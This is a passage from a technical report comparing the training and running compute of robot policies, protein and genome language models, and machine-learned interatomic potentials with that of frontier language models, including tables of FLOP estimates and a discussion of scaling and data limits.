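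If someone managed that, the compute gap as Epoch AI measures it might barely change. The teacher would not run on the robot, so the teacher's training compute would probably not count, even though the robot would benefit from it.

### Running the model off the robot

Moving the model to a nearby server or a data centre raises the cap on model size most. At about 10 runs a second, estimates by Jiang and colleagues imply a limit of roughly 4 billion parameters on a Thor and 80 billion on a B100. The compute needed for compute-optimal training grows with the square of model size, so a nearly 20-fold larger model could use about 350 times the compute.

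Yu and colleagues showed that a policy can be larger still. Their 552-billion-parameter version took 216 milliseconds per prediction on four H200s, only 1.9 times as long as a 2-billion-parameter version on one H200. The large model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the policy runs only the first half of its layers, without generating any text. On a real robot the delay rose to 384 milliseconds, but the robot plugged in a charger in 114 seconds, compared with 147 for the small model, because it lined up the plug more quickly.

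This is strong evidence against a hard cap on size, but weaker evidence that robots need such a large model. In the same test, the 552-billion-parameter version succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, while the far smaller π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had pretrained on robot data, succeeded in 8. When the researchers moved the charger or the socket, the larger model succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and π0.5 in 7.

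The network adds some delay, but usually less than a faster chip saves. Jiang and colleagues estimate a total delay of 28 milliseconds for π0 on a B100 over 5G, compared with 53 on a Thor without a network. The delay rises to 273 milliseconds over 4G to a distant data centre, which is longer than any delay used in π0.7's training. *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (Potts, 2026) reports Microsoft research in which moving the model off the robot could improve both task success and efficiency. A rover on the Moon or a robot in a building with patchy reception has to run its model onboard.

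Chiam and colleagues expect large developers to keep only the fast part of the model on the robot. Jiang and colleagues found this setup slower than running everything on the server, because the server has to send the robot a large block of intermediate results. Over 5G, that transfer alone takes 258 milliseconds. A design like Helix, whose planner passes on only a short list of numbers, would largely avoid this delay.

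Several robots can share a chip. Chiam and colleagues ran DreamZero for seven simulated clients on one B300 chip, and 99% of predictions arrived within 1.16 seconds, less than the 1.6 seconds of movement each prediction covers. They had not checked whether their faster settings made the robot worse at its tasks.

For a company with as much data as Generalist, what limits compute can depend on where the model runs. A compute-optimal model for its 500,000 hours of data would have 9 billion to 90 billion parameters. That is too large for a Thor to run 10 times a second, so speed is the tighter limit on the robot. On a data-centre chip, the maximum size is near the top of that range, and data would probably run short first. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) reported a robot model of that size in October, which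 suggests that some developers are already moving beyond the usual range.

### Simulations and large screens in science

The cap on model size is harder to avoid in simulations of atoms. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the forces on a set of atoms. A computer uses these forces to move the atoms slightly, then runs the model again. Each step usually covers about one femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), because the fastest atomic vibrations last only about ten femtoseconds. Simulating one nanosecond therefore takes about a million runs, and simulating a microsecond takes about a billion.

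If each run takes one millisecond, a microsecond of simulation takes 12 days. At 216 milliseconds per run, the speed of the 552-billion-parameter robot policy, the same simulation would take nearly seven years. Additional chips can each handle some of the atoms, but every step has to wait for the one before it. These simulations often run on data-centre chips already, so moving them elsewhere gains little. The main remaining options are to train a small potential for longer or to distil a larger one into it.

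Screening proteins is easier to speed up, because the candidates don't depend on each other and the work can be split across any number of chips. For a protein of 300 amino acids, one pass through a model with a trillion parameters takes about 6e14 FLOP. Screening a million candidates would take about 480 hours on one H100 running at 35% of its peak speed, or about five hours on 100 of them, which a large company could easily afford.

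A billion candidates, or a million that each need 1,000 passes, would take the large model 480,000 chip-hours. A model with 3 billion parameters could do the same work in about 1,400 chip-hours. With eight chips, a university laboratory would finish in about a week using the small model and in almost seven years using the large one. Running costs therefore give such laboratories a good reason to prefer small protein models, but a company with thousands of chips has much less reason to do so.

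## Protein and genome models

Even the largest protein and genome models have used hundreds of times less training compute than Grok 4. Running costs can't explain the gap at companies with thousands of chips. Biologists have collected billions of sequences, so the field, unlike robotics, is not short of raw data. Researchers disagree about whether larger models are better, and the answer depends on what the models are used to predict.

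### What the models learn from

Proteins are chains built from 20 common kinds of amino acids. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, and protein language models train on these strings. A masked language model predicts hidden letters in a sequence from the rest. A causal language model predicts each letter from the ones before it, as the models behind chatbots do. Neither task requires labeled data, but the sequences still carry information about biology because evolution tends to eliminate organisms whose proteins don't work.

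Structure predictors, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models, take a protein's sequence and predict where each atom sits in the folded protein. They learn mainly from structures measured in laboratories. AlphaFold also uses a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up related proteins from many organisms. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often needs a matching change on the other.

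Genome models learn to predict DNA sequences, which use only four letters. Their training data include the instructions for proteins and the long stretches between them, some of which control when a cell makes each protein.

### Training compute of the leading models

The table gives the training compute of six well-known models and the ratio of Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP to each.

| Model | Developer | Released | Main training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Gap to Grok 4 |
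|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 15B | Meta | 2022 | Protein sequences | 9e22 | 5,600 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | BioMap and Tsinghua University | 2023 | Protein sequences | 6e23 | 830 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind | 2024 | Structures | 2e22 to 5e22 | 10,000 to 25,000 |
| ESM3 98B | EvolutionaryScale | 2024 | Sequences, structures and functions | 1.07e24 | 470 |
| Evo 2 40B | Arc Institute and others | 2025 | DNA | 2.2e24 | 220 |
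| ESMC 6B | EvolutionaryScale and Biohub | 2026 | Protein sequences | 2.37e23 | 2,100 |

The ESM3 and ESMC totals come from their developers. The ESM-2 and Evo 2 totals are estimates from the rule C ≈ 6ND. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen et al., 2024) reports that Meta trained ESM-2 on nearly 1 trillion tokens. Arcadia Science describes Evo 2 as a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The xTrimoPGLM total is from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. xTrimoPGLM's developers used 768 A100 chips for more than five months, which, combined with Epoch AI's total, implies that the chips ran at about 18% of their peak speed.

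The compute estimate for AlphaFold 3 is the least certain in the table. Google DeepMind trained the model for about 20 days on 256 A100 chips, and the estimate's range assumes the chips ran at 15% to 35% of peak speed. The fleet Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025 could repeat the run in less than a minute, assuming the same efficiency as in the earlier RT-2 calculation.

Biohub's official model card, *ESMC*, confirms the total of 2.37e23 FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute used to train ESM3, which was released two years earlier. But the team built ESMC about a year and a half before its full release in 2026, according to Sal Candido of Biohub, the nonprofit research organisation that acquired EvolutionaryScale, in Benchling's *Behind the Model*. The *Model Card for esmc-600m-2024-12* already describes a family of models with up to 6 billion parameters. Plotting these models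 by release date would therefore show a fall in compute that did not happen.

Biohub also released ESMFold2, a structure predictor that uses ESMC with its parameters frozen. If ESMC's training compute counts toward ESMFold2, as it would under Epoch AI's rule for robots, ESMFold2's total is roughly 5 to 12 times that of AlphaFold 3. Nearly all of that compute was used for training on sequences, so a structure predictor can use far more compute than structure data alone would support.

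### Slower growth since 2021

In early 2024, Epoch AI calculated that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 each year over the previous six years. When Villalobos and Atanasov later announced an enlarged version of Epoch AI's database of biology models, they described rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 and a notable slowdown afterwards.

The database covered 361 models, of which 163 had compute estimates. Epoch AI split these into 66 protein and DNA language models and 97 specialised models, such as AlphaFold, and kept those that were among the four largest of their kind at release. That left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. Two joined trend lines with different slopes fitted each group better than a single line.

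| Type of model | Date of slowdown | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Protein language models | May 2021 (December 2020 to October 2022) | 3.7x (2.0x to 6.0x) |
| Specialised models | May 2022 (January 2020 to November 2022) | 2.2x (1.1x to 7.4x) |

The ranges in brackets come from bootstrapping and are wide. Frontier language models have grown fivefold a year, so the central estimates imply that the compute gap widens by about 1.4 times a year for protein language models and 2.3 times for specialised ones. But both ranges include fivefold growth, which would keep the gap constant. When Epoch AI used the ten largest models at each date instead of four, estimated growth fell to 2.7x for protein language models and rose to 4.3x (range 0.3x to 22x) for specialised ones. The slowdown is also uncertain, because a single line fitted some of the resampled data better.

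Individual compute estimates are also uncertain, with error margins in Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* ranging from a factor of 3 for the most reliable entries to a factor of 31 for the most speculative. Missing models are less of a concern. Epoch AI argues that it probably hasn't overlooked a very large model, since expensive models with good results attract attention.

Part of the fast early growth was probably a one-time jump, as biologists moved from small academic models to the methods and hardware that language researchers already used. Later growth depended more on whether larger models were worth training.

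### What happens when developers repeat the standard data

Most protein language models train on UniRef, a public collection that groups similar sequences so that common protein families don't dominate. The version used for Meta's ESM-2 had about 65 million sequences and 20 billion tokens, with one token per amino acid. Meta went through the data about 45 times during training. Cheng and colleagues note that increasing ESM-2 from 3 billion to 15 billion parameters improved it only marginally.

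To test whether the data were the cause, they trained models of 150 million and 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. They trained one set of models with 13 passes through a standard UniRef collection of about 15 billion tokens. The causal model improved little at the larger size. The masked model did worse because, at 3 billion parameters, it overfitted, memorising its training sequences. They tried three ways of repeating the data with the large masked model, and it overfitted each time. A masked model can use the letters on both sides of a gap, which probably makes a sequence easier to memorise.

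The other set of models trained on 939 million sequences with 194 billion tokens. About 72% of the training mix came from a database built largely on metagenomic data, which researchers produce by extracting DNA from soil, seawater or an animal's gut, sequencing all of it and working out which proteins it codes for. With the added variety, error on familiar proteins kept falling steadily, and the models did much better on 3,000 newer proteins with no detectable similarity to the training set. Model size and the number of training tokens stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the plateau came from the data.

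Cheng and colleagues then trained about 260 models on the larger collection, at budgets from 1e18 to 1e21 FLOP, to work out how best to spend compute. They found that with ten times the compute, a causal model should be about four times larger and train on three times the data, which is fairly close to the balance for text. A masked model should be six times larger and train on only 1.7 times the data. At the best model sizes, a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 6% for causal models and 7.5% for masked ones.

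Researchers trained a 10.7-billion-parameter protein model with the same amount of compute as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, using less repetitive data, and it did better on a range of tasks. Developers had therefore been losing performance by choosing data and model size poorly, which more compute alone would not have fixed.

Protein researchers don't yet have a scaling rule as dependable as the one for text, and other studies disagree about the best model size. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) reports that a 35-million-parameter model reached a perplexity comparable to those of ESM-2 15B and xTrimoPGLM-100B after a single pass through its data. Such comparisons are fragile because perplexity depends heavily on how closely the test proteins resemble each model's training set. ESMC also departs from the formula for masked models. At 2.37e23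 FLOP, the formula gives about 85 billion parameters and 480 billion tokens, but ESMC has 6 billion parameters and was trained on 6.2 trillion tokens. Its developers describe only the two smaller versions as trained past the optimal point.

### ESMC and steady gains in structure

ESMC is the strongest evidence that protein models can use more compute. EvolutionaryScale trained it on about 2.8 billion sequences, compared with roughly 50 million for ESM-2, and most of the increase came from metagenomic data. The training data included 2 billion clusters of similar sequences from the Joint Genome Institute, 372 million from the MGnify database and 83 million from UniRef. Metagenomic sequences made up 64% of the training mix for the first million steps and 37.5% for the last half-million.

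The main test measures how well the model has learned which amino acids touch in the folded protein. For a protein of length L, researchers take the L pairs that the model most confidently predicts to be in contact and check what fraction are. Yoo explains in *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides on the ESMC preprint, that a simple statistical model extracts these predictions from inside ESMC. The researchers fitted it to only 20 proteins and tested it on 20,775, so nearly all the knowledge of contacts must come from ESMC.

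In EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*, precision rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, and small experiments accurately predicted the results of the larger models. Each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last, so the paper's phrase "non diminishing returns" is misleading. The gains must eventually shrink because precision can't exceed 100%, but there was no sign of a plateau at 6 billion parameters.

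The 600-million-parameter ESMC performs about as well as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, and both took about 2e22 FLOP to train. At that scale, the extra data and new methods produced a smaller model that needs less compute to run, but they did not reduce training compute. ESMC gained more from further scaling. ESM-2 15B used five times as much compute as the 3-billion version and improved little, while ESMC 6B used 11 times as much as the 600-million version and beat every ESM-2 model by a wide margin. The data may not account for all of this difference, because EvolutionaryScale also changed the architecture, but the controlled experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that the data accounts for much of it.

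The gains carry over to predicting complete structures. Yoo reports that ESMFold2 became more accurate, for both single proteins and bound pairs, as the underlying ESMC model was trained with more compute. According to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*, ESMFold2 correctly predicted 50% of complexes between an antibody and its target without an alignment, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3 with one. Each figure has a margin of two percentage points, so the difference could be chance. With an alignment, ESMFold2 reached 53%. Matching AlphaFold 3 without an alignment is useful because antibodies change so quickly that they often lack the evolutionary record an alignment requires.

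Latent Space's *ESM*, a podcast episode with Biohub's Alex Rives, presents the result as an example of the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more compute tend to beat designs built on expert knowledge. But its hosts add that ESMFold2 still depends indirectly on the alignments AlphaFold 2 used, because its training data include structures predicted by AlphaFold 2.

Biohub (2026) also used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and tested them in the laboratory. Of the compact designs, 36% to 88% worked, as did 15% to 29% of those based on antibodies. The design process also involved a search through many candidate sequences, so these results don't show how much the size of the language model contributed.

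### When larger models predict mutations worse

Drug developers and geneticists often want to know what happens if one amino acid in a protein changes to another. ProteinGym, the standard test for this, combines 217 laboratory experiments, many of which measured thousands of mutations in a single protein. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the mutations in exactly the measured order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the measured one.

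On this test, larger protein language models often do worse. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, cite three examples:

| Model family | Sizes that did better | Sizes that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 650 million, 3 billion | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion, 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion, 3 billion | 10 billion, 46 billion |

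In May 2025, Pascal Notin, who led the development of ProteinGym, published an essay titled *Have we hit the scaling wall for protein language models?* and answered yes. On ProteinGym, performance levelled off at about 1 billion parameters and declined beyond about 5 billion, while much smaller models that use alignments and structures led the ranking. The Evo models, which train on DNA, were near the bottom. That is a poor result for the field's largest training run, although ProteinGym doesn't test the DNA between genes, where a genome model is most useful.

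More sequences don't reliably help either. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, compared 14 versions of AMPLIFY, a small protein language model, each trained on the UniRef database as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. The average score rose in some years and fell in others, and never exceeded 0.38. It declined between 2018 and 2021 even though UniRef gained about a billion sequences. Spinner and colleagues interpret the fluctuations as a sign that the models have not reached data saturation, since the choice of sequences still matters.

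The experiment used one model size and one training run per year, so it can't show whether a larger model would have made better use of the extra data. Results for some proteins did improve consistently. For beta-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6. Results also tended to improve more for proteins with many known relatives than for those with few.

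### Why the two results differ

The decline on ProteinGym comes largely from the way researchers turn a language model into a predictor of mutations. They compare the probability the model gives to the mutated amino acid with the probability it gives to the original:

score = log p(mutant) − log p(original)

A score near zero suggests that a mutation is harmless, and a strongly negative score suggests that it is damaging. If the model assigns equal probability to all 20 amino acids at every position, every mutation scores zero. If it assigns the original amino acid a probability of nearly 1 at every position, every mutation gets a strongly negative score. In both cases, the scores do little to distinguish damaging mutations from harmless ones.

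Training pushes a model towards rating most mutations as harmful, because it teaches the model to give the original amino acids as high a probability as possible. Larger models do this better. Hou and colleagues found that ESM-2 models predicted the effects of mutations best when they gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3, and that models of all sizes performed similarly near that value. For PTEN, a protein that suppresses tumours, a 150-million-parameter model's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth. The 8-million and 15-billion-parameter versions both had correlations below 0.3, the first because it rated most mutations as nearly harmless and the second because it rated most as harmful.

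Contact prediction avoids this problem because researchers read the contacts from connections inside the network rather than from its final probabilities. It also benefits directly from model size. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues, 2024) found that ESM-2 predicts structure from statistics about short, interacting stretches of sequence, and a larger model trained on more families can store more of these statistics. Mutation prediction relies more on fine differences within one family, which a small model can learn from an alignment of that family's members.

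The two tests also differ in how closely they relate to the model's training data. Evolution keeps contacts that hold a protein together, so they leave a clear trace in sequences. A laboratory may instead measure how strongly a protein binds a chosen molecule, which may have had little effect on whether the organism survived. *Protein Language Models* (2024), the paper that introduced AMPLIFY, points out that the case for scaling depends on sequence databases accurately reflecting which proteins work well. Consistent with this explanation, Spinner and colleagues found that newer data improved scores most consistently on tests that measured an organism's growth or survival.

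The scaling wall is therefore partly a problem with the scoring method. Hou and colleagues expect it to disappear when developers train a model on measured mutations, because the model no longer has to use sequence probabilities as a substitute for function. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (Bhatnagar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Larger versions of its model, ProGen3, gained more from further training on laboratory data, even though the largest had done worse without it. Larger versions also generated working proteins from a much wider range of families.

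*Feature Reuse and Scaling* (2024) describes 370 experiments in which researchers reused protein language models for other prediction tasks. Pretraining improved performance on almost all the tasks, but for most, performance did not keep improving with more pretraining, because these tasks relied on simple features that the models learned early. A laboratory working on one of these tasks has little reason to pay for a larger model.

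### How much compute the sequences could use

Epoch AI estimated in early 2024 that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. At about 207 amino acids each, the average in Cheng and colleagues' collection, these sequences contain roughly 1.4 trillion tokens. If proteins behaved like text, training a compute-optimal model on one pass through them would take about 6e23 FLOP. The formula for causal protein models gives about 8e23. Both figures are slightly less than the compute used to train ESM3.

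The formula for masked models gives about 3e25 FLOP and a model with more than 3 trillion parameters, because it puts most of any extra compute into model size. This estimate extrapolates from experiments that used about 30,000 times less compute. ESMC's actual design also differs greatly from the formula's result, which is a reason not to rely on the estimate.

Developers can also repeat the data. If ESMC's sequences have the same average length, EvolutionaryScale went through them about ten times without reaching a plateau. Going by the results for text, four passes with a correspondingly larger model would raise the useful compute from 6e23 to about 1e25 FLOP. That would be ten times ESM3's compute and 40 times ESMC's, but only a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

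The supply of useful data is smaller than 7 billion sequences, because metagenomic databases contain many fragments with one or both ends missing and UniRef's newer entries increasingly resemble older ones. However, Spinner and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth may have up to a trillion microbial species, most of which nobody has sequenced. MGnify grew by 20% between 2022 and 2023. Because usable compute increases with the square of the data, growth at that rate would support only 44% more compute a year, far less than the 3.7-fold annual growth in the training compute of protein language models.

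DNA data leaves more room to increase training compute. By the text rule, a model with about 465 billion parameters could use 2.6e25 FLOP in one pass through Evo 2's 9.3 trillion DNA letters, about 12 times the compute used to train Evo 2. This estimate is probably too high, because a DNA letter can carry at most two bits of information, less than a typical text token, and genomes contain long repetitive stretches.

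### Measured structures and functions

Laboratory measurements are much scarcer than sequences. In early 2024, the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of measured structures, held about 213,000 entries, or one for every 33,000 known sequences. It was growing by 6.5% a year, a rate that would double it in 11 years. Determining a structure can take months, whereas a sequencing machine reads large numbers of genes at once.

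Developers can add predicted structures to their training data. Google DeepMind's public database had 214 million, and Biohub has since predicted 1.1 billion with its own models. Predicting structures turns compute into training data, but the predictions repeat the errors of the models that made them. Biohub's *ESMFold2* warns that the Protein Data Bank has little information on the different shapes a protein can take, on chemical changes that cells make to proteins, and on proteins without a fixed shape. A model trained on predictions based on the same archive can't easily fill those gaps.

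Measurements of function are even scarcer, and a small number can help a model more than years of new sequences. When Spinner and colleagues gave a simple statistical model 10% of the measurements in each ProteinGym experiment, the average correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.52, and with 80% it reached about 0.675. These results are somewhat generous because they split the mutations at random, so the model had often seen other mutations at the same position. In stricter tests that kept positions separate, more measurements still helped consistently, but newer sequence data did not.

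The beta-lactamase results are similar. A simple model trained on one earlier experiment predicted later ones with a correlation of about 0.6. Without any measurements, AMPLIFY reached that level only with sequence data from about 2020 onwards. Adding a second and third experiment raised the simple model's score above that of every AMPLIFY version without measurements. The experiments covered nearly the same mutations, so this result partly shows that laboratories can reproduce each other's findings and is weaker evidence about proteins that nobody has tested.

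The ProGen3 results suggest that larger models gain more from laboratory data. If so, a large new set of measurements could quickly make bigger training runs worthwhile. Biology would then have a compute overhang, in which chips and sequences are already available and the pace of laboratory work limits progress. Structure prediction could probably use some of that capacity now, since ESMFold2 improved with more sequence training and ESMC used much less compute than the largest protein models.

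## Materials and molecular simulation models

Meta's UMA-L, released in 2025, had the largest well-documented training run for a model of atoms, at about 2e22 FLOP. It used about 24,000 times less compute than Grok 4 and 100 times less than Evo 2. Training data for models of atoms are computed, whereas robot recordings and protein measurements come from the physical world. Developers who need more data can therefore use compute to generate it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how accurate the calculations are and what people use the predictions for.

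### How an interatomic potential learns

Interatomic potentials usually learn to predict energies and forces calculated with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that calculates how electrons are distributed around a given arrangement of nuclei. DFT would be exact if physicists knew the formula for one part of the energy, which covers the electrons' more complicated effects on each other. Instead, they use approximate formulas called functionals. PBE is a common functional for materials and takes fairly little compute, while r2SCAN is newer and generally more accurate.

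DFT's running time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the system makes the calculation take eight times as long. A potential's running time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) reports that a potential can cut a calculation from hours with DFT to less than a second.

Training adjusts the model to reproduce the DFT results. A typical loss for a structure of n atoms is

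loss = λ_E·|E_model − E_DFT|/n + λ_F·(1/n)·Σ|F_model − F_DFT|

where E is the energy, F the force on an atom, the sum runs over all atoms, and the two λ constants set how much each kind of error matters. Forces supply most of the information. A 50-atom molecule gives one energy and 150 force components.

Many potentials calculate forces from the slope of the predicted energy, which keeps a simulation from gaining or losing energy for no physical reason. Training then requires second derivatives, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* that this doubles computation and memory use. For the small and medium versions of UMA, Meta avoided much of this extra computation and memory use by first training the network to predict forces directly and switching to slopes only in the last stage.

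### Training compute of the leading potentials

The rule C ≈ 6ND is far too low for these models, because they apply the same parameters to every pair of neighbouring atoms. Wood and colleagues count 9 FLOP per parameter for each pair. With 30 neighbours per atom, that makes about 270 FLOP per parameter per atom. UMA-L has 700 million parameters and went through 2.58 million pretraining steps of 44,000 atoms each, so

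270 × (7 × 10^8 parameters) × (1.14 × 10^11 atoms) ≈ 2.1e22 FLOP

The result is rough because the factor of 270 is for the medium model's settings, but it is consistent with Wood and colleagues' planned budget of around 1e22 FLOP. Meta used 128 H100 chips for 25 days of pretraining, which means the chips ran at about 8% of their peak speed.

For most other potentials, only the chip time is public. Their totals in the table are based on the assumption that the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed, which is high for this kind of network, so the totals are upper limits.

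| Model | Year | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Gap to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME potential | 2023 | 4 TPUv3 chips for a month at full speed | up to 1.3e21 | at least 380,000 |
| MatterSim, 5 million parameters | 2024 | As many atoms as UMA-L | about 1.5e20 | 3 million |
| UMA-L | 2025 | Operation count | 2.1e22 | 24,000 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 2026 | 20,000 H100-hours | up to 2.5e22 | at least 20,000 |
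| MatRIS-MoE, small | 2026 | One pass through 473 million structures | 3e21 to 7e22 | 7,000 to 170,000 |
| DPA-4.1-MAX | 2026 | 3,600 chip-hours | up to 4.5e21 | at least 110,000 |
| ILMlip-XXL | 2026 | 35 chip-hours | up to 1e20 | at least 5 million |

The estimates in the first two rows are the least reliable. Zhou and colleagues list the four chips used for Google DeepMind's GNoME but no training time, so the figure of one month is a guess. *MatterSim* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft model meant to work across elements, temperatures and pressures, and the estimate for it uses the amount of data and the compute per atom from UMA-L. MatRIS-MoE, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has a wide range because the operation counts and the speeds its developers report differ by roughly a factor of ten.

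Those developers also tested a version with 11.5 billion parameters on two supercomputers, without training it fully. On the faster machine, it ran at 1.2e18 operations a second. At that speed, UMA-L's pretraining would take five hours and a run of 5e26 FLOP would take 13 years. A month at that speed would provide 150 times the compute used to pretrain UMA-L, so academic researchers can already use machines much larger than the field's training runs have needed.

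Recent leaders have also used less chip time. *ILMlip* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) reports that DPA-4.1-MAX led Matbench Discovery in November 2026. In this test, a model predicts which of about 250,000 hypothetical crystals are stable and receives an F1 score of up to 1. DPA-4.1-MAX scored 0.935 after 3,600 chip-hours of training. The medium UMA model scored 0.929 after 129,000 chip-hours, though its training also covered molecules and catalysts, which the test does not cover. ILMlip-XXL reached 0.91 after 35 hours. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also reports a large fall in the compute needed to train on very large datasets. Part of the gap therefore exists because researchers have found ways to reach the same score with less compute, and because they want small models for simulations that run them millions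 of times.

### What the training data cost

Meta combined five collections of DFT calculations to train UMA.

| Dataset | Contents | Structures used for UMA | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMat24 | Inorganic materials | 101 million | PBE |
| OMol25, early version | Molecules | 76 million | ωB97M-V |
| OC20, extended | Catalyst surfaces | 229 million | RPBE |
| OMC25 | Molecular crystals | 25 million | PBE with a correction |
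| ODAC25 | Porous materials for capturing carbon dioxide | 29 million | PBE with a correction |

The total is 459 million structures. The earlier potential CHGNet had 1.6 million in 2023, so the supply grew nearly 300-fold in two years. Growth has slowed since then. Zhou and colleagues had 473 million in 2026, including a new collection of polymers.

*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full OMol25 dataset contains more than 140 million calculations and took billions of processor core-hours. If "billions" means at least two billion, each calculation took about 14 core-hours on average. Assuming that a core sustains a moderate 10 billion operations a second, that is about 5e14 FLOP. UMA-L needs about 1e13 FLOP to train once on a molecule of average size, so labelling a molecule took about 50 times as much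 computation as one training pass over it.

Two billion core-hours come to 7e22 FLOP at the same speed, more than three times UMA-L's pretraining compute. Adding this to the pretraining compute cuts the gap to Grok 4 from a factor of 24,000 to about 5,400. Ten billion core-hours would cut it to 1,300. Including the other four datasets would reduce it further, though many models share the same labels, so it would be unfair to attribute all of that compute to one model. Even so, most of the field's computation goes into producing training examples, so counting only training makes its compute use look much smaller than it is.

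GNoME used compute to generate more training data. Its networks proposed crystals, density functional theory (DFT) calculations checked the promising ones, and the results went back into the training set. By the end, DFT confirmed more than 80% of the structures the networks picked as stable. Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies* quotes the GNoME researchers as saying that in materials science, unlike in language and vision, "we can continue to generate data".

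### Returns to more data and compute

According to Graphcore's *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery*, GNoME's prediction error on unfamiliar structures fell as a power law with the size of the training set. Later studies also varied compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules. When a molecule is rotated, its energy stays the same and its forces rotate with it. The networks differed in how much of this was built in rather than learned.

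| Network | Compute exponent | Error left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in symmetry | 0.14 | 72% |
| EGNN, simple directional features | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC, distances and angles | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN, detailed directional features | 0.40 | 40% |
| UMA, dense version | 0.18 | 67% |

The last row comes from Wood and colleagues' own fits, which cover 1e18 to 1e20 FLOP. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.61, and loss fell as model size to the power 0.29. Multiplying the exponents gives 0.18, the exponent for loss against compute.

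UMA is based on eSEN, so the difference between 0.40 and 0.18 is surprising. The most likely reason is that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used neutral molecules and a single functional, whereas UMA had to learn five kinds of matter and several functionals at once. Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) found a similar sensitivity to training data in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, where they trained three types of potential on 10,000 to 1.16 million structures. The exponent for data varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 depending only on how they chose the structures. Elaborate methods for picking a diverse set often did worse than random choice, and models did best when their training chemistry resembled the test chemistry. Energy errors also fell faster than force errors, so a scaling law for energy alone overstates how quickly simulations will improve.

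Models with built-in symmetry may or may not perform best at larger scale. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors*, a 2025 paper, reports that a plain Transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, came close to eSEN's accuracy on OMol25. Plain Transformers also suit existing chips and software better. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left them out because theirs became unstable at larger sizes.

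Extending Wood and colleagues' formula from UMA-L's training compute to 5e26 FLOP gives a model of about 500 billion parameters, trained on about 32 billion structures, or 70 times as much data as UMA-L. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that model size and data should grow equally, which would raise the data requirement to about 220 times. At OMol25's minimum of 14 core-hours each, 32 billion labels would take 460 billion core-hours, or about four years on the 12.4 million cores of LineShine, the faster of Zhou and colleagues' two supercomputers. However, the labels would take only 1.6e25 FLOP, about 3% of the compute for the training run. This estimate extends the fit by more than six orders of magnitude, and nobody could run a simulation with a potential of that size, but it suggests that data need not limit the field to training runs of 2e22 FLOP.

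Repeating data might help as well. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained networks for 100 passes on 1% of their molecules. When they randomly rotated the molecules, the network without built-in symmetry followed the same power law as it had with fresh data. Repetition worked less well at larger scale, where Wood and colleagues stopped training UMA after two or three passes because it began to overfit.

Wood and colleagues also saw signs that increasing model size was helping less. UMA's small, medium and large versions scored 0.92, 0.93 and 0.93 on Matbench Discovery, a crystal test that is nearly saturated, and they doubted that still larger models would do better on it. On energies of mixed-metal alloys, UMA-L had a larger error than the medium model, at 24.8 against 19.0 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. A version with 5.6 billion total parameters barely beat UMA-L, and they suspected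 that the dataset was too small for it. For molecules in electrolytes, however, UMA-L had less than half the medium model's energy error, so there is still room for improvement on harder chemistry.

### Errors in the reference calculations

A perfect potential would still repeat every mistake of the method that labelled its data. If the model's error m and the reference method's error r are independent, the typical error against experiment is

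total error = √(m² + r²)

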